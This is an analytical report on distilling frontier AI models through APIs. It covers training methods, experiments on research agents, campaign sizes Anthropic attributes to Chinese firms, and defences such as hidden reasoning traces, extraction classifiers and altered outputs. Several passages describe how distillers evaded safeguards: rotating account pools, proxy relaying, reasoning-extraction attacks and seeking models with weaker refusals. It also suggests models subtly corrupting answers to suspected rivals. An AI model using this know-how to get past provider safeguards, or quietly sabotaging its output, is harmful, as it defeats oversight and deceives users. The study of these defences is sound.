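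Most companies that train large models could afford a thousand agents. Thirty thousand would be a serious expense, though a company of Alibaba's size might be able to afford it.

The API price also covers the chips that run the agents, which a thief would have to provide. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A rival that uses agents through an API leaves the owner to supply that computing power and can keep its own chips for experiments.

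### Why more agents may not help much without more chips

Agents speed up only some of the work. Suppose a research project takes ten days of thinking, coding and analysis, and ten days of waiting for experiments. If agents do the thinking, coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 11 days instead of 20, or 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could only double the speed, because the experiments would still take ten days. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

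A rival with fewer chips would gain less from the same agents. With a fifth of the owner's chips, for example, it would need 50 days to run experiments that take the owner ten.

| Who does the project | Thinking, coding and analysis | Experiments | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner without agents | 10 days | 10 days | 20 days | – |
| Owner with agents | 1 day | 10 days | 11 days | 1.8 times |
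| Rival without agents | 10 days | 50 days | 60 days | – |
| Rival with agents | 1 day | 50 days | 51 days | 1.2 times |
| Rival whose agents also double the speed of its experiments | 1 day | 25 days | 26 days | 2.3 times |

The rival gains much more if the agents also help it get more out of its chips, perhaps by improving its kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on the hardware. Agents tend to do well when results are easy to check, and it is easy to tell whether a kernel has become faster. But the gains are limited, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, because a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can only get twice as fast.

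The real proportions are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That suggests experiments matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how long researchers spend waiting for them.

A company with plenty of agents might also need fewer experiments, because the agents could choose them more carefully. The main uncertainty about the value of API access is probably how far research labour can replace computing power in this way. One attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Answers from managers at companies that are short of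 chips would be especially useful.

Some ideas may also produce gains only in large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for initial training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. If those estimates are right, a rival limited to small training runs gains less from each new idea, however many agents it uses.

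A rival that rents its researcher also misses out on recursive self-improvement. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model of this loop, progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or chips if

a + (b × c) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Here *a* is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, *b* is the effect of the AI's capability on discovery, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on the AI's capability. Historical estimates of *a* are below 1 because new ideas get harder to find.

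The model describes a developer that uses its own AI. For a rival that rents one, *c* is zero, because the rival's better algorithms don't improve the AI on the owner's servers. Only *a* remains, so the rival's research would speed up whenever the owner released a better AI, but the acceleration couldn't sustain itself until the rival had an AI good enough to replace the rented one.

For now this may not disadvantage the rival much, because the owners don't seem to have reached self-sustaining acceleration either. Cunningham and colleagues very roughly estimate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by 15%. Even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, is only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the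 gain per point to be rising.

### What the owner can see and take away

A rival has to show the model its code, data and some of its plans to get useful help, and all of this passes through the owner's servers. Anthropic presumably knows that Alibaba was working on model architecture because it could examine Alibaba's requests. Anthropic also reports that Zhipu's staff, when collecting answers on hacking, switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

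Using an API can reveal a company's research plans to the provider. An employee of a Chinese technology company was analysing internal documents with what they believed was a DeepSeek model. Anthropic says DeepSeek was secretly relaying the requests to Claude. The requests contained the full specifications, organisational structure and strategic objectives of a flagship AI programme. A company that knew it was using Claude would be more careful about what it shared, but an agent that sees less of the project can't help as much with it.

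A rival can hide some of its work from the model's owner. In an unrelated case involving biology research, a platform reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which is meant to keep the contents of exchanges from being stored. A rival could also split a project among several accounts or several developers' models, so that each owner would see only part of it.

In principle, a model's owner can cut off a rival's access at any time, but bans have interrupted access more than they have ended it. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. The biology platform was back within days of a ban, and it had also arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. A rival that loses one developer's model may therefore switch to another's.

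Still, the more a rival depends on the API, the more an interruption would hurt it. It would keep the code and results it had already received, but a company that had replaced much of its engineering staff with agents rented through the API would lose most of its workforce if it were cut off. It would also have to trust the agents' work. The US agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. If a developer did the same to a suspected competitor's research requests, one plausible-looking bug in the training code could waste weeks of scarce chip time.

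### Why research use is harder to detect than harvesting

Harvesting answers on a large scale is repetitive. Anthropic says Alibaba inserted the same prompt into each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and at its peak generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The US agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise.

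A rival's engineer can ask for help with a crashed training run without triggering any of these warnings. A startup or a university could send the same request. Checking it for bad intent won't help, because the engineer really does want to fix the crash. The owner objects only to who is asking, and proxy services conceal that. Measures against copying, such as hiding the model's reasoning, don't help much either, because the repaired code runs just as well. Refusing all requests for help with AI research would turn away honest customers too.

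Automated monitoring can cover a lot of traffic, but people can read very little of it. Anthropic's offline monitor for its own agents flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. That monitor looks for dangerous behaviour by agents, which is probably easier to define than helping a rival company.

A rival that relied heavily on agents would find it much harder to hide among ordinary customers than one that used a few hundred engineers with AI assistants. If each of the 1,000 agents in the price example completed an exchange every 30 seconds, they would produce about 2.9 million exchanges a day, close to Alibaba's peak. But as more legitimate companies run thousands of agents, heavy traffic will become a weaker sign that something is wrong.

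## How much research ability distillation transfers

A rival that has trained a student model on an automated researcher's work keeps the student even if the owner closes the rival's account, and can use it to help develop the next model. So distillation could be worth much more than access, if the student is good enough. How good the student is depends partly on which training methods an API allows, and partly on whether research skill transfers as easily as skill at short mathematics problems.

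### The training methods and what an API allows

Most distillation through an API is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text. The rival adjusts the student's weights to minimise

loss = − Σ log p(token | the prompt and all earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote, and the sum runs over the whole response. In the earlier example, the teacher answers "42". If the student gives that token a probability of 60%, it adds −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 97%, the token adds only 0.03.

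The same formula applies to a research agent's whole session. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) trains students to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and actions at each step, given everything the teacher had seen and done by then. The students don't learn to predict error messages and test results, because those come from the computer.

If the rival can see the teacher's probability for every possible token, it can train the student to match all of them. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

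KL = Σ P(v) × log [P(v) / Q(v)]

P(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, Q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives 97% to "42", 2% to "13" and 1% to all other tokens combined, while the student gives the same three 60%, 10% and 30%. The divergence is about 0.40, and it falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

Both methods train the student on text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it token by token. Training minimises the average, over the student's own attempts, of

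Σ [log Q(token) − log P(token)]

If the student writes "13", which it gave a probability of 10% and the teacher gave 2%, the term is ln 5, or about 1.6, and training makes "13" less likely. The student is corrected on its own mistakes, instead of learning from examples by a teacher that rarely makes them. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team reported that a student trained this way scored 74.4% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 55.0% when trained on ready-made answers. The method also used about a tenth as much computing power as reinforcement learning.

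Finally, the teacher can write tasks and judge answers for the student's reinforcement learning. A common version, called GRPO, has the student attempt each problem several times and computes

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 1.7 and each failure's is about −0.6. If all four fail, every score equals the average, so the student learns nothing from the problem.

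| Method | What the teacher must return | Does an ordinary API allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | Text | Yes, with as much of the reasoning as the API shows |
| Matching token probabilities | A probability for every possible token | No, although probabilities for the few likeliest tokens would allow a rough version |
| Correcting the student's own attempts | The teacher's probability for each token the student wrote | Not exactly, but the teacher can criticise or rewrite an attempt in words |
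| Writing tasks and judging answers | Tasks, tests and scores, all as text | Yes |

These are technical limits, and a developer's terms of service may forbid all four. Lambert notes in Interconnects that API models can't be distilled in the original sense, because they don't expose the right information. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what rivals do.

The richer methods are mostly available to developers working with their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes developers using distillation to compress large models, merge several specialists into one model, and restore skills that later training had erased. Some methods partly get around the limits of an API. In 2025, Microsoft researchers trained a second model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and used its output to improve the student without access to the teacher's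 probabilities.

### From copying style to copying reasoning

In 2023 several small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT. To test this, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters (individual weights) on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters thought the results competitive with ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitations closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without much of its ability. Starting from a stronger base model helped far more than collecting more answers.

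DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025 by fine-tuning open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing worked reasoning from its R1 model. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1. A base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%.

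The examples contained long worked solutions instead of the short replies used in 2023, the base models were stronger, and AIME answers are easy to check. DeepSeek also owned the teacher and could use its complete reasoning, whereas most closed APIs now hide or summarise theirs. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but neither exactly matches the situation of a rival copying a closed model in 2026.

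*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why distilled models can beat models trained only with reinforcement learning. The distilled models used logical connectors much more often, tried several approaches to a problem, and commented more often on their own thinking. A base model could presumably discover these habits by trial and error, but learning them from examples is faster.

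### Students trained with and without reasoning

Three experiments from 2026 compare students that had access to reasoning with students that saw only answers.

| Student | Benchmark | With reasoning | Answers only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | MATH-500 (competition problems) | 67.8% | 31.4% | Jiang |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 76.0% | 68.4% | Zhang and colleagues, cited by Panfilov and colleagues |
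| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | GSM8K (school word problems) | 52–55% | 3.4% | Allouah and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | MATH (competition problems) | 12–16% | 11% | Allouah and colleagues |

Jiang used Qwen3-14B as the teacher and stripped its responses down to the final answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 prompts and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning was hidden, so they trained another model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from the visible response and summary. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues trained their student on responses from commercial frontier models.

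The same student lost 36 points when trained without reasoning in one experiment and fewer than 8 in another, probably because "answers only" meant different things. Jiang's student saw only final answers, whereas an ordinary visible response from GPT-5.4 mini would usually include some explanation. The GSM8K score may also be very low because a model trained to answer immediately could lose its habit of working things out first and do worse than before training. Jiang didn't test the student before training either, so those figures show how much the student loses without reasoning rather than how much it gains from distillation.

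Removing reasoning did not hurt coding performance in Jiang's experiment. The baseline student scored 91.5% on a set of Python problems, and the one trained on code without explanations did at least as well. Jiang's explanation is that the program itself embodies the reasoning. A research agent's output is full of code, commands and test scripts, which its owner can't hide from a customer who needs to run them. A student could probably learn much of the engineering side of research from this output without seeing any of the teacher's private reasoning. The reasons for choosing one experiment over another are less likely to appear in the code.

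### How much of the gap a student closes

A score of 70% means little without knowing where the student began and how good the teacher is. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) uses a simple measure of recovery:

share of gap closed = (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

A student that rises from 20% to 50% when its teacher scores 80% has closed half the initial gap. The fraction of the gap closed becomes unstable when the student's starting score is close to the teacher's, and it can exceed 100% because a student can outscore its teacher.

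The students in that study had fewer than a billion parameters and learned to summarise text. They closed 92% of the gap on the length of their summaries but only 12% on faithfulness to the source. Gudibande and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that the visible features of good work are easier to copy than what makes it correct. An average across both measures would have hidden this difference, so any single figure for how much distillation transfers can mislead.

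How much ability transfers also depends on the relation between teacher and student. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) measures the share of the gap between them that remains after on-policy distillation. The only kind of teacher that consistently closed the gap efficiently was a copy of the student that had already been through reinforcement learning. The remaining gap tended to be smaller when the student's 16 most likely tokens overlapped more with the teacher's top 16. An outside teacher improved a student trained on two subjects, but the student's performance collapsed with four.

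Claude and GPT are not descended from a rival's own model, so these results suggest that copying them is harder than one would expect from the best laboratory numbers. But the experiments used a method that needs token probabilities, and fine-tuning on text may depend less on the two models being related.

A stronger teacher usually helps, within limits. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compares teachers on reasoning tasks and finds that a much stronger teacher generally produces a better student. On some logic tasks, though, distillation barely worked with any teacher, and some students performed worse than before.

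Some of the failures come from using very small students. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, gave students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a teacher's correct solution and tested whether they could finish it. On average, a student with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71.0% of the time, and one with 4 billion 91.9%. The companies accused of distilling frontier models train students far larger than either, which should follow the teacher's reasoning more easily than the students in most academic experiments. Those experiments may therefore understate what a well-equipped rival can do.

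Anthropic claims, citing its own unpublished research, that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than the recent campaigns collected. It also says that distilled models gained dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects. If so, distilling a frontier model's reasoning now improves abilities well outside the training data, which distilling ChatGPT did not do in 2023. Anthropic gives no scores, student model sizes or comparison with other training data, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is.

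### Students tested on AI research

Cai and colleagues come closest to directly testing how much research ability distillation transfers. They used GPT-5 to turn 1,000 topics into 555 working machine-learning research tasks, each small and with starter code, an automatic score and, where needed, a real dataset. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, using one chip per attempt, which produced about 34,000 sessions. The researchers filtered these down to roughly 17,000 for training student models from the Qwen3 family.

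GPT-5, the teacher, never improved on the starter code in 195 of the 555 tasks, and in 72 of those 195 it never produced a valid solution.

| Student | MLGym before | MLGym after | MLAgentBench before | MLAgentBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.911 | 0.963 | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.892 | 0.973 | 0.044 | 0.215 |
| 14 billion parameters | 0.929 | 0.984 | 0.126 | 0.420 |

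In both benchmarks, an agent tries to improve a baseline program through repeated experiments, and higher scores are better. The gains on MLGym were between 6% and 9%. On MLAgentBench, the largest student more than tripled its score, though it started low. Scores varied widely between runs. The 14-billion-parameter student's final score of 0.420 had a standard deviation of 0.193 across three runs. On a third benchmark, which involves tuning a small language model, the students improved the final result by about 5%.

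These figures measure how much the students improved, not how close they came to GPT-5. Training also changed how the students failed. Untrained models tended to repeat the same ineffective edits until they ran out of turns. Trained students escaped these loops and tried something else, and learning to abandon an approach that isn't working is a modest but real part of research skill. Their most common failure became submitting results in the wrong format.

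It is less clear how much of the gain depended on having a frontier teacher. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-5's sessions with ones from Qwen3-32B, an open model, the students still gained about 3% on MLGym. The scores varied so much between runs that this gain could be noise. The open teacher also supplied far fewer usable sessions, about 2,100, so the comparison is not a fair test of teacher quality. If open teachers are nearly as useful as closed ones for this kind of work, blocking access to closed models will provide less protection.

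Cai and colleagues also point out that imitation teaches students to execute and refine experiments but doesn't explicitly train exploration or scientific novelty. Executing and refining experiments is also the kind of work OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents already do best. A student distilled from today's systems would mainly learn to work like an able research engineer, because its teachers have little scientific judgement to copy. There is almost no evidence so far on whether judgement would transfer from a better teacher.

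### How large the campaigns have been, and what they cost

Anthropic has published several counts of exchanges by companies it accuses of distilling Claude.

| Company | Period or date of report | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | 28.8 million |
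| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |

The February campaigns total over 16 million exchanges. The two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

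The totals also mix different activities. Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's exchanges were for cleaning reasoning that Zhipu had already extracted. DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, sent back Claude's replies, and saved at least some of those replies for training. An exchange may therefore be a training example, a step in preparing one, or a reply that nobody trained on.

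Even the largest campaign would have been affordable at ordinary prices. Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 output tokens at $25 per million:

151 million × 2,000 = 302 billion tokens

302,000 million tokens × $25 per million = about $7.5 million

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's February campaigns had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. At that length, Alibaba's bill would be roughly $38 million to $94 million, or less if many of the tokens were input tokens, which are cheaper. Stolen API keys and shared subscriptions would also have reduced the bill.

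Training on the text costs little by comparison. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token. For a student that uses 30 billion parameters for each token, one pass over 302 billion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10²² calculations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second would need about 38,000 hours, so 1,000 such chips could finish in about a day and a half.

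Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens of example responses to fine-tune Olmo 3, and he thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. A campaign like Alibaba's could supply more than that even on the low assumption, so the amount of data is unlikely to limit a large distiller. Lambert says the hard part is fitting the data into an existing training process, because a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student unexpectedly worse.

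### Is distillation the "core" of Chinese AI development?

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation is "the core" of the accused companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They publish no measurement of how good the companies' models would have been without distilled data.

The scale of the campaigns shows that the companies valued the data, as does the speed of MiniMax's response to a new model. Anthropic says that when it released the model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But a company may work hard to get data that improves its model only moderately, especially when the data is cheap.

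The advisory's account of DeepSeek is inconsistent with the release dates of two models it lists. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and it dates R1 to early 2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither could have been used to train the original V3 or R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. Both also came out after DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 and after the period the agencies give.

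The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating until the end of 2025, but they don't name any. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are on the list and came out early enough that DeepSeek could have distilled them for the original releases. But we can't tell from the list how much distillation contributed to R1's breakthrough. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published, so Moonshot could have used it without covert access to an API.

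Testing the claim properly would require training the same model with and without the distilled data and comparing the results. The accused companies could do this, and perhaps have done so internally. Outsiders have only indirect evidence, such as how far open models trail closed ones, which Epoch AI put at about four months in May 2026. Many of the strongest open models come from the accused companies, and one would expect a short, steady lag if they were training on each new American model soon after its release.

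Other explanations fit equally well. Following is easier once a leader has shown that something works, and companies everywhere learn from published papers and from each other's former staff. The Chinese companies also do capable research of their own. Lambert thinks their approach to benchmarks makes them look closer to the frontier than they are. A lag measured between public releases also leaves out the time American developers spend using a model internally before they release it.

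Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90% to 99%, which may provide a better test. If the reduction lasts and distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, they should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. If the lag hardly changes, that claim about their strategy will look wrong, although the companies could also be using stored data or switching to other teacher models.

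A four-month lag could matter more if the leaders automate their research. If their progress doubles in speed, they cover in four months what used to take eight. A distiller that stays four months behind could therefore face a growing gap in capability.

### Whether long research tasks distil as well as short ones

Most of the experiments above use problems that a model can answer in one response. A research project may involve hundreds of steps, and small differences in reliability per step then have large effects. If a single failed step makes the whole task fail, the chance of success is the reliability per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

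| Reliability per step | Success over 50 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% (teacher) | 95% | 61% |
| 99.5% (student) | 78% | 8% |

The student looks like a decent imitation on the short task but is nearly useless on the long one, even though it still gets 199 out of 200 steps right. A rival that judged its student by short benchmarks could badly overestimate how much ability it had copied.

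Real agents can recover from mistakes. If the student noticed and repaired four out of five of its errors, only 0.1% of steps would do lasting damage, and its success rate over 500 steps would rise from 8% to 61%. The student's success on long tasks therefore depends heavily on whether distillation transfers the ability to recover.

A student trained by ordinary imitation may not learn to recover from its own mistakes, because it learns from situations that the teacher got into. Once it makes a mistake that the teacher would have avoided, it is in a situation its training never covered, and further mistakes become more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) warns that keeping only clean successes can remove error recovery from the training data, while keeping a failed decision along with its correction can teach the student to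 recover. The survey describes researchers turning towards giving students guidance on the situations they reach themselves.

Cai and colleagues got their best results by keeping only sessions whose final score beat the baseline. A session could include several failed experiments and their repairs and still meet that standard, so their students probably saw examples of recovery, and the result need not conflict with that warning.

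A rival can also use an ordinary API to get guidance on its student's own mistakes. The rival runs the student until the student gets stuck, sends the teacher the full history, and asks what to do next. The rival gets text rather than token probabilities, and pays more because the teacher has to read that history. This would still address the main weakness of plain imitation.

Long sessions are also hard to train on. About 35% of Cai and colleagues' raw sessions exceeded their limit of 32,768 tokens. Cutting these sessions short produced worse students than leaving them out, so the final students trained only on sessions within the limit. A company with more chips could train on longer sessions, but it would also have to produce them.

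A rival might want 17,000 successful sessions, the number Cai and colleagues used, each lasting 500 exchanges of 2,000 tokens. If the teacher succeeded 35% of the time, as OpenAI's agents did in October on tasks that take a person four to eight hours, the rival would need about 49,000 attempts. The output tokens would cost around $1.2 million, though rereading the history at every step could add much more. Copying a mathematician takes only text, but copying a researcher also requires running experiments. If each attempt kept eight chips busy for eight hours, the rival would need 3.1 million chip-hours of its own, which would cost nearly $8 million at $2.50 an hour.

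The rival would also need a way to tell good sessions from bad ones. A program can quickly check the answer to a competition problem, but it may take months to learn whether an experiment was worth running. A rival that can't judge this will train its student on the teacher's poor choices along with its good ones.

The strongest counterargument is that the rival can improve a distilled student afterwards through reinforcement learning, which could teach it to recover from its own errors. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning brought significant further gains in its distilled models, though the models it released had not gone through that step.

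As Beren argued, distillation mostly helps reinforcement learning get started. Suppose a base model solves hard tasks once in 1,000 attempts. If it tries each task eight times, fewer than 1% of these groups of eight attempts will contain a success to learn from. If distillation raises its success rate to 5%, about 34% of the groups will. Even a poor imitation could therefore greatly reduce the computing power that reinforcement learning needs, and the student's score straight after distillation would understate what the rival had gained.

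But reinforcement learning on long research tasks takes a lot of compute. Eight attempts at one task, each using eight chips for eight hours, take 512 chip-hours, so one pass through 10,000 tasks would take about 5 million chip-hours. The rival has to generate those attempts itself, as Lambert pointed out. A rival with plenty of chips could use distillation to skip the slow early stage of reinforcement learning and then continue the training itself. A rival short of chips would probably end up with a student that does well on short tasks and fails on long ones.

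A distilled model may also overtake its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Claude Sonnet, the smaller model, outperformed Claude Opus, and he credits much of this to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from versions of Opus. A rival would have to do this using only the text the API returned, without Anthropic's full access to the teacher.

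## Whether hiding reasoning and altering outputs prevents copying

Everything a distiller learns from a closed model comes through the API, so the developer can try to return less, or to return text that makes poor training data, but the output must still be useful enough to sell. Developers have concentrated on hiding the reasoning trace because student models learn more from it than from answers alone, and many customers can work without reading it.

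### Returning less

The simplest approach is to show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026).

Hiding reasoning is harder with research agents because they need to reuse their earlier reasoning. An agent that concluded at step 12 that a bug was in the data loader should still have its reasons available at step 40. A developer can keep the reasoning hidden by giving the customer's software an encrypted copy, which the software sends back with each request but cannot read.

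If that reasoning can move between accounts or models, it is only as safe as the least protected place where a model can read it. Anthropic has therefore restricted its movement. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, API accounts opened since 31 August can't change certain earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can't read the newer models' reasoning. Only the organisation that made the original request can use a Sonnet 5.5 reasoning trace. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), OpenAI's API similarly drops the reasoning that followed an earlier message if the customer edits that message.

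Developers also use classifiers (models trained to recognise a particular kind of content) to catch attempts to make a model reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. OpenAI's classifiers also check the text that a model sends to outside tools, in case it contains the model's reasoning.

These measures hurt honest customers. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding it can let a faulty process run for longer. A research team might lose days of chip time this way. A summary may give some warning, but it could easily leave out the odd step that would have made an engineer suspicious.

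Some developers also had to update software that relied on editing earlier context, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive. It charges only where it estimates that it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Customers whose legitimate requests are wrongly blocked in those cases still pay for them.

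A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but agents make a lot of requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and the errors were independent, an agent that made 500 requests would hit at least one wrongful block 39% of the time:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The true rate may be much lower, and one block wouldn't necessarily ruin a project. But errors are probably more common in certain kinds of work. Researchers who study how language models reason would presumably trigger an extraction filter more often than a shop's customer service bot would.

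Developers can withhold token probabilities too. Libon and colleagues say many providers used to return them but have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. In the earlier arithmetic example, the teacher gave the wrong answer "13" a probability of 2%. A rival that saw only the answers would have to ask the same question about 4,900 times to estimate that figure with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, since 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.002² = 4,900. Those repeated queries would give it the probabilities at only one position in the text.

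Returning only the few most likely tokens and their probabilities is a compromise that protects more when the model is less certain. In the example, the top two tokens account for 99% of the probability, so the rival would learn almost everything. The rival would learn much less when the probability was spread over dozens of continuations, as it might be when the model is choosing an experiment. But customers who use the probabilities to judge a model's confidence would also lose that information in those cases, which is when they most want it.

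### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Distillers have sometimes got around these protections. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such effort, which had begun by early July, and the measures above are partly a response to it.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported a 90% to 99% reduction in harvested data, measured in reasoning tokens. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer of these tokens than before. CNN Chile reported that on some days the amount was too small to measure. Anthropic considers its safeguards about as robust as those that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

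These are Anthropic's own figures, and KultureGeek points out that they are not an independent audit. They also measure what leaves Anthropic's platform rather than how good the resulting students are, and the two need not be proportional. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and partly on the computing power available to train it.

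A very large campaign could lose most of its data and still have plenty. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over three months. If a campaign of that size lost 90% of its reasoning data, it would still have the equivalent of about 15 million exchanges. If it lost 99%, it would have about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to produce its successful distilled models in January 2025. This comparison is rough, because many of Alibaba's exchanges may not have been usable training examples and newer student models may need more data than DeepSeek's did. But it suggests that a hundredfold reduction could matter much more than a tenfold one.

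The number of reasoning tokens also leaves out the answers. A distiller that can no longer get the reasoning can keep collecting code, explanations and tool use, which would not appear in Anthropic's figure.

The improvement might not last. Anthropic expects a permanent contest with distillers, and says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new defences. The October figures cover the period soon after the change, and distillers might do better after a few months to adapt.

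OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers, adapting to the defences, tried to recover reasoning that a model had generated while answering an earlier prompt. On average they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones.

This is a large improvement, though an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose OpenAI tried 500 attacks, and 499 never worked but one worked every time. The average success rate would be 0.2%, but a rival that found the working attack could use it on every request until OpenAI noticed. If each attack instead worked once in 500 attempts, large-scale collection would be slow and conspicuous. Both cases give the same average, but the second seems closer to the truth because OpenAI would presumably fix any attack it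 found to be reliable.

### Making answers worse to learn from

A developer can also alter the answers it provides. It might reword each response, insert errors, cut long responses short, or change how it samples words from the model. All these methods rely on doing more harm to a model trained on the answers than to customers.

Jiang tested several of these defences in *DistillGuard* with the two Qwen models described earlier. Jiang trained the student on 10,000 altered responses and then tested it in mathematics, Python programming and conversation. Protection was measured as the student's score under a defence divided by its score without one, so a ratio of 1 means the defence had no effect.

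| Defence | Versions tested | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording by another model | Three strengths | No consistent loss; at full strength, mathematics was 69.4%, compared with 67.8% undefended |
| Deliberately wrong responses | 5%, 15% and 30% of responses | Mathematics and programming stayed within about 3% of the undefended scores; conversation fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 at the highest rate |
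| Cutting responses short | 512 and 1,024 tokens | Lost at most 7% on any test |
| Removing the working | One | Mathematics fell to 31.4%; programming did not suffer |

The nine versions and three tests gave 27 ratios. Only one, for mathematics without the working, was below 0.93.

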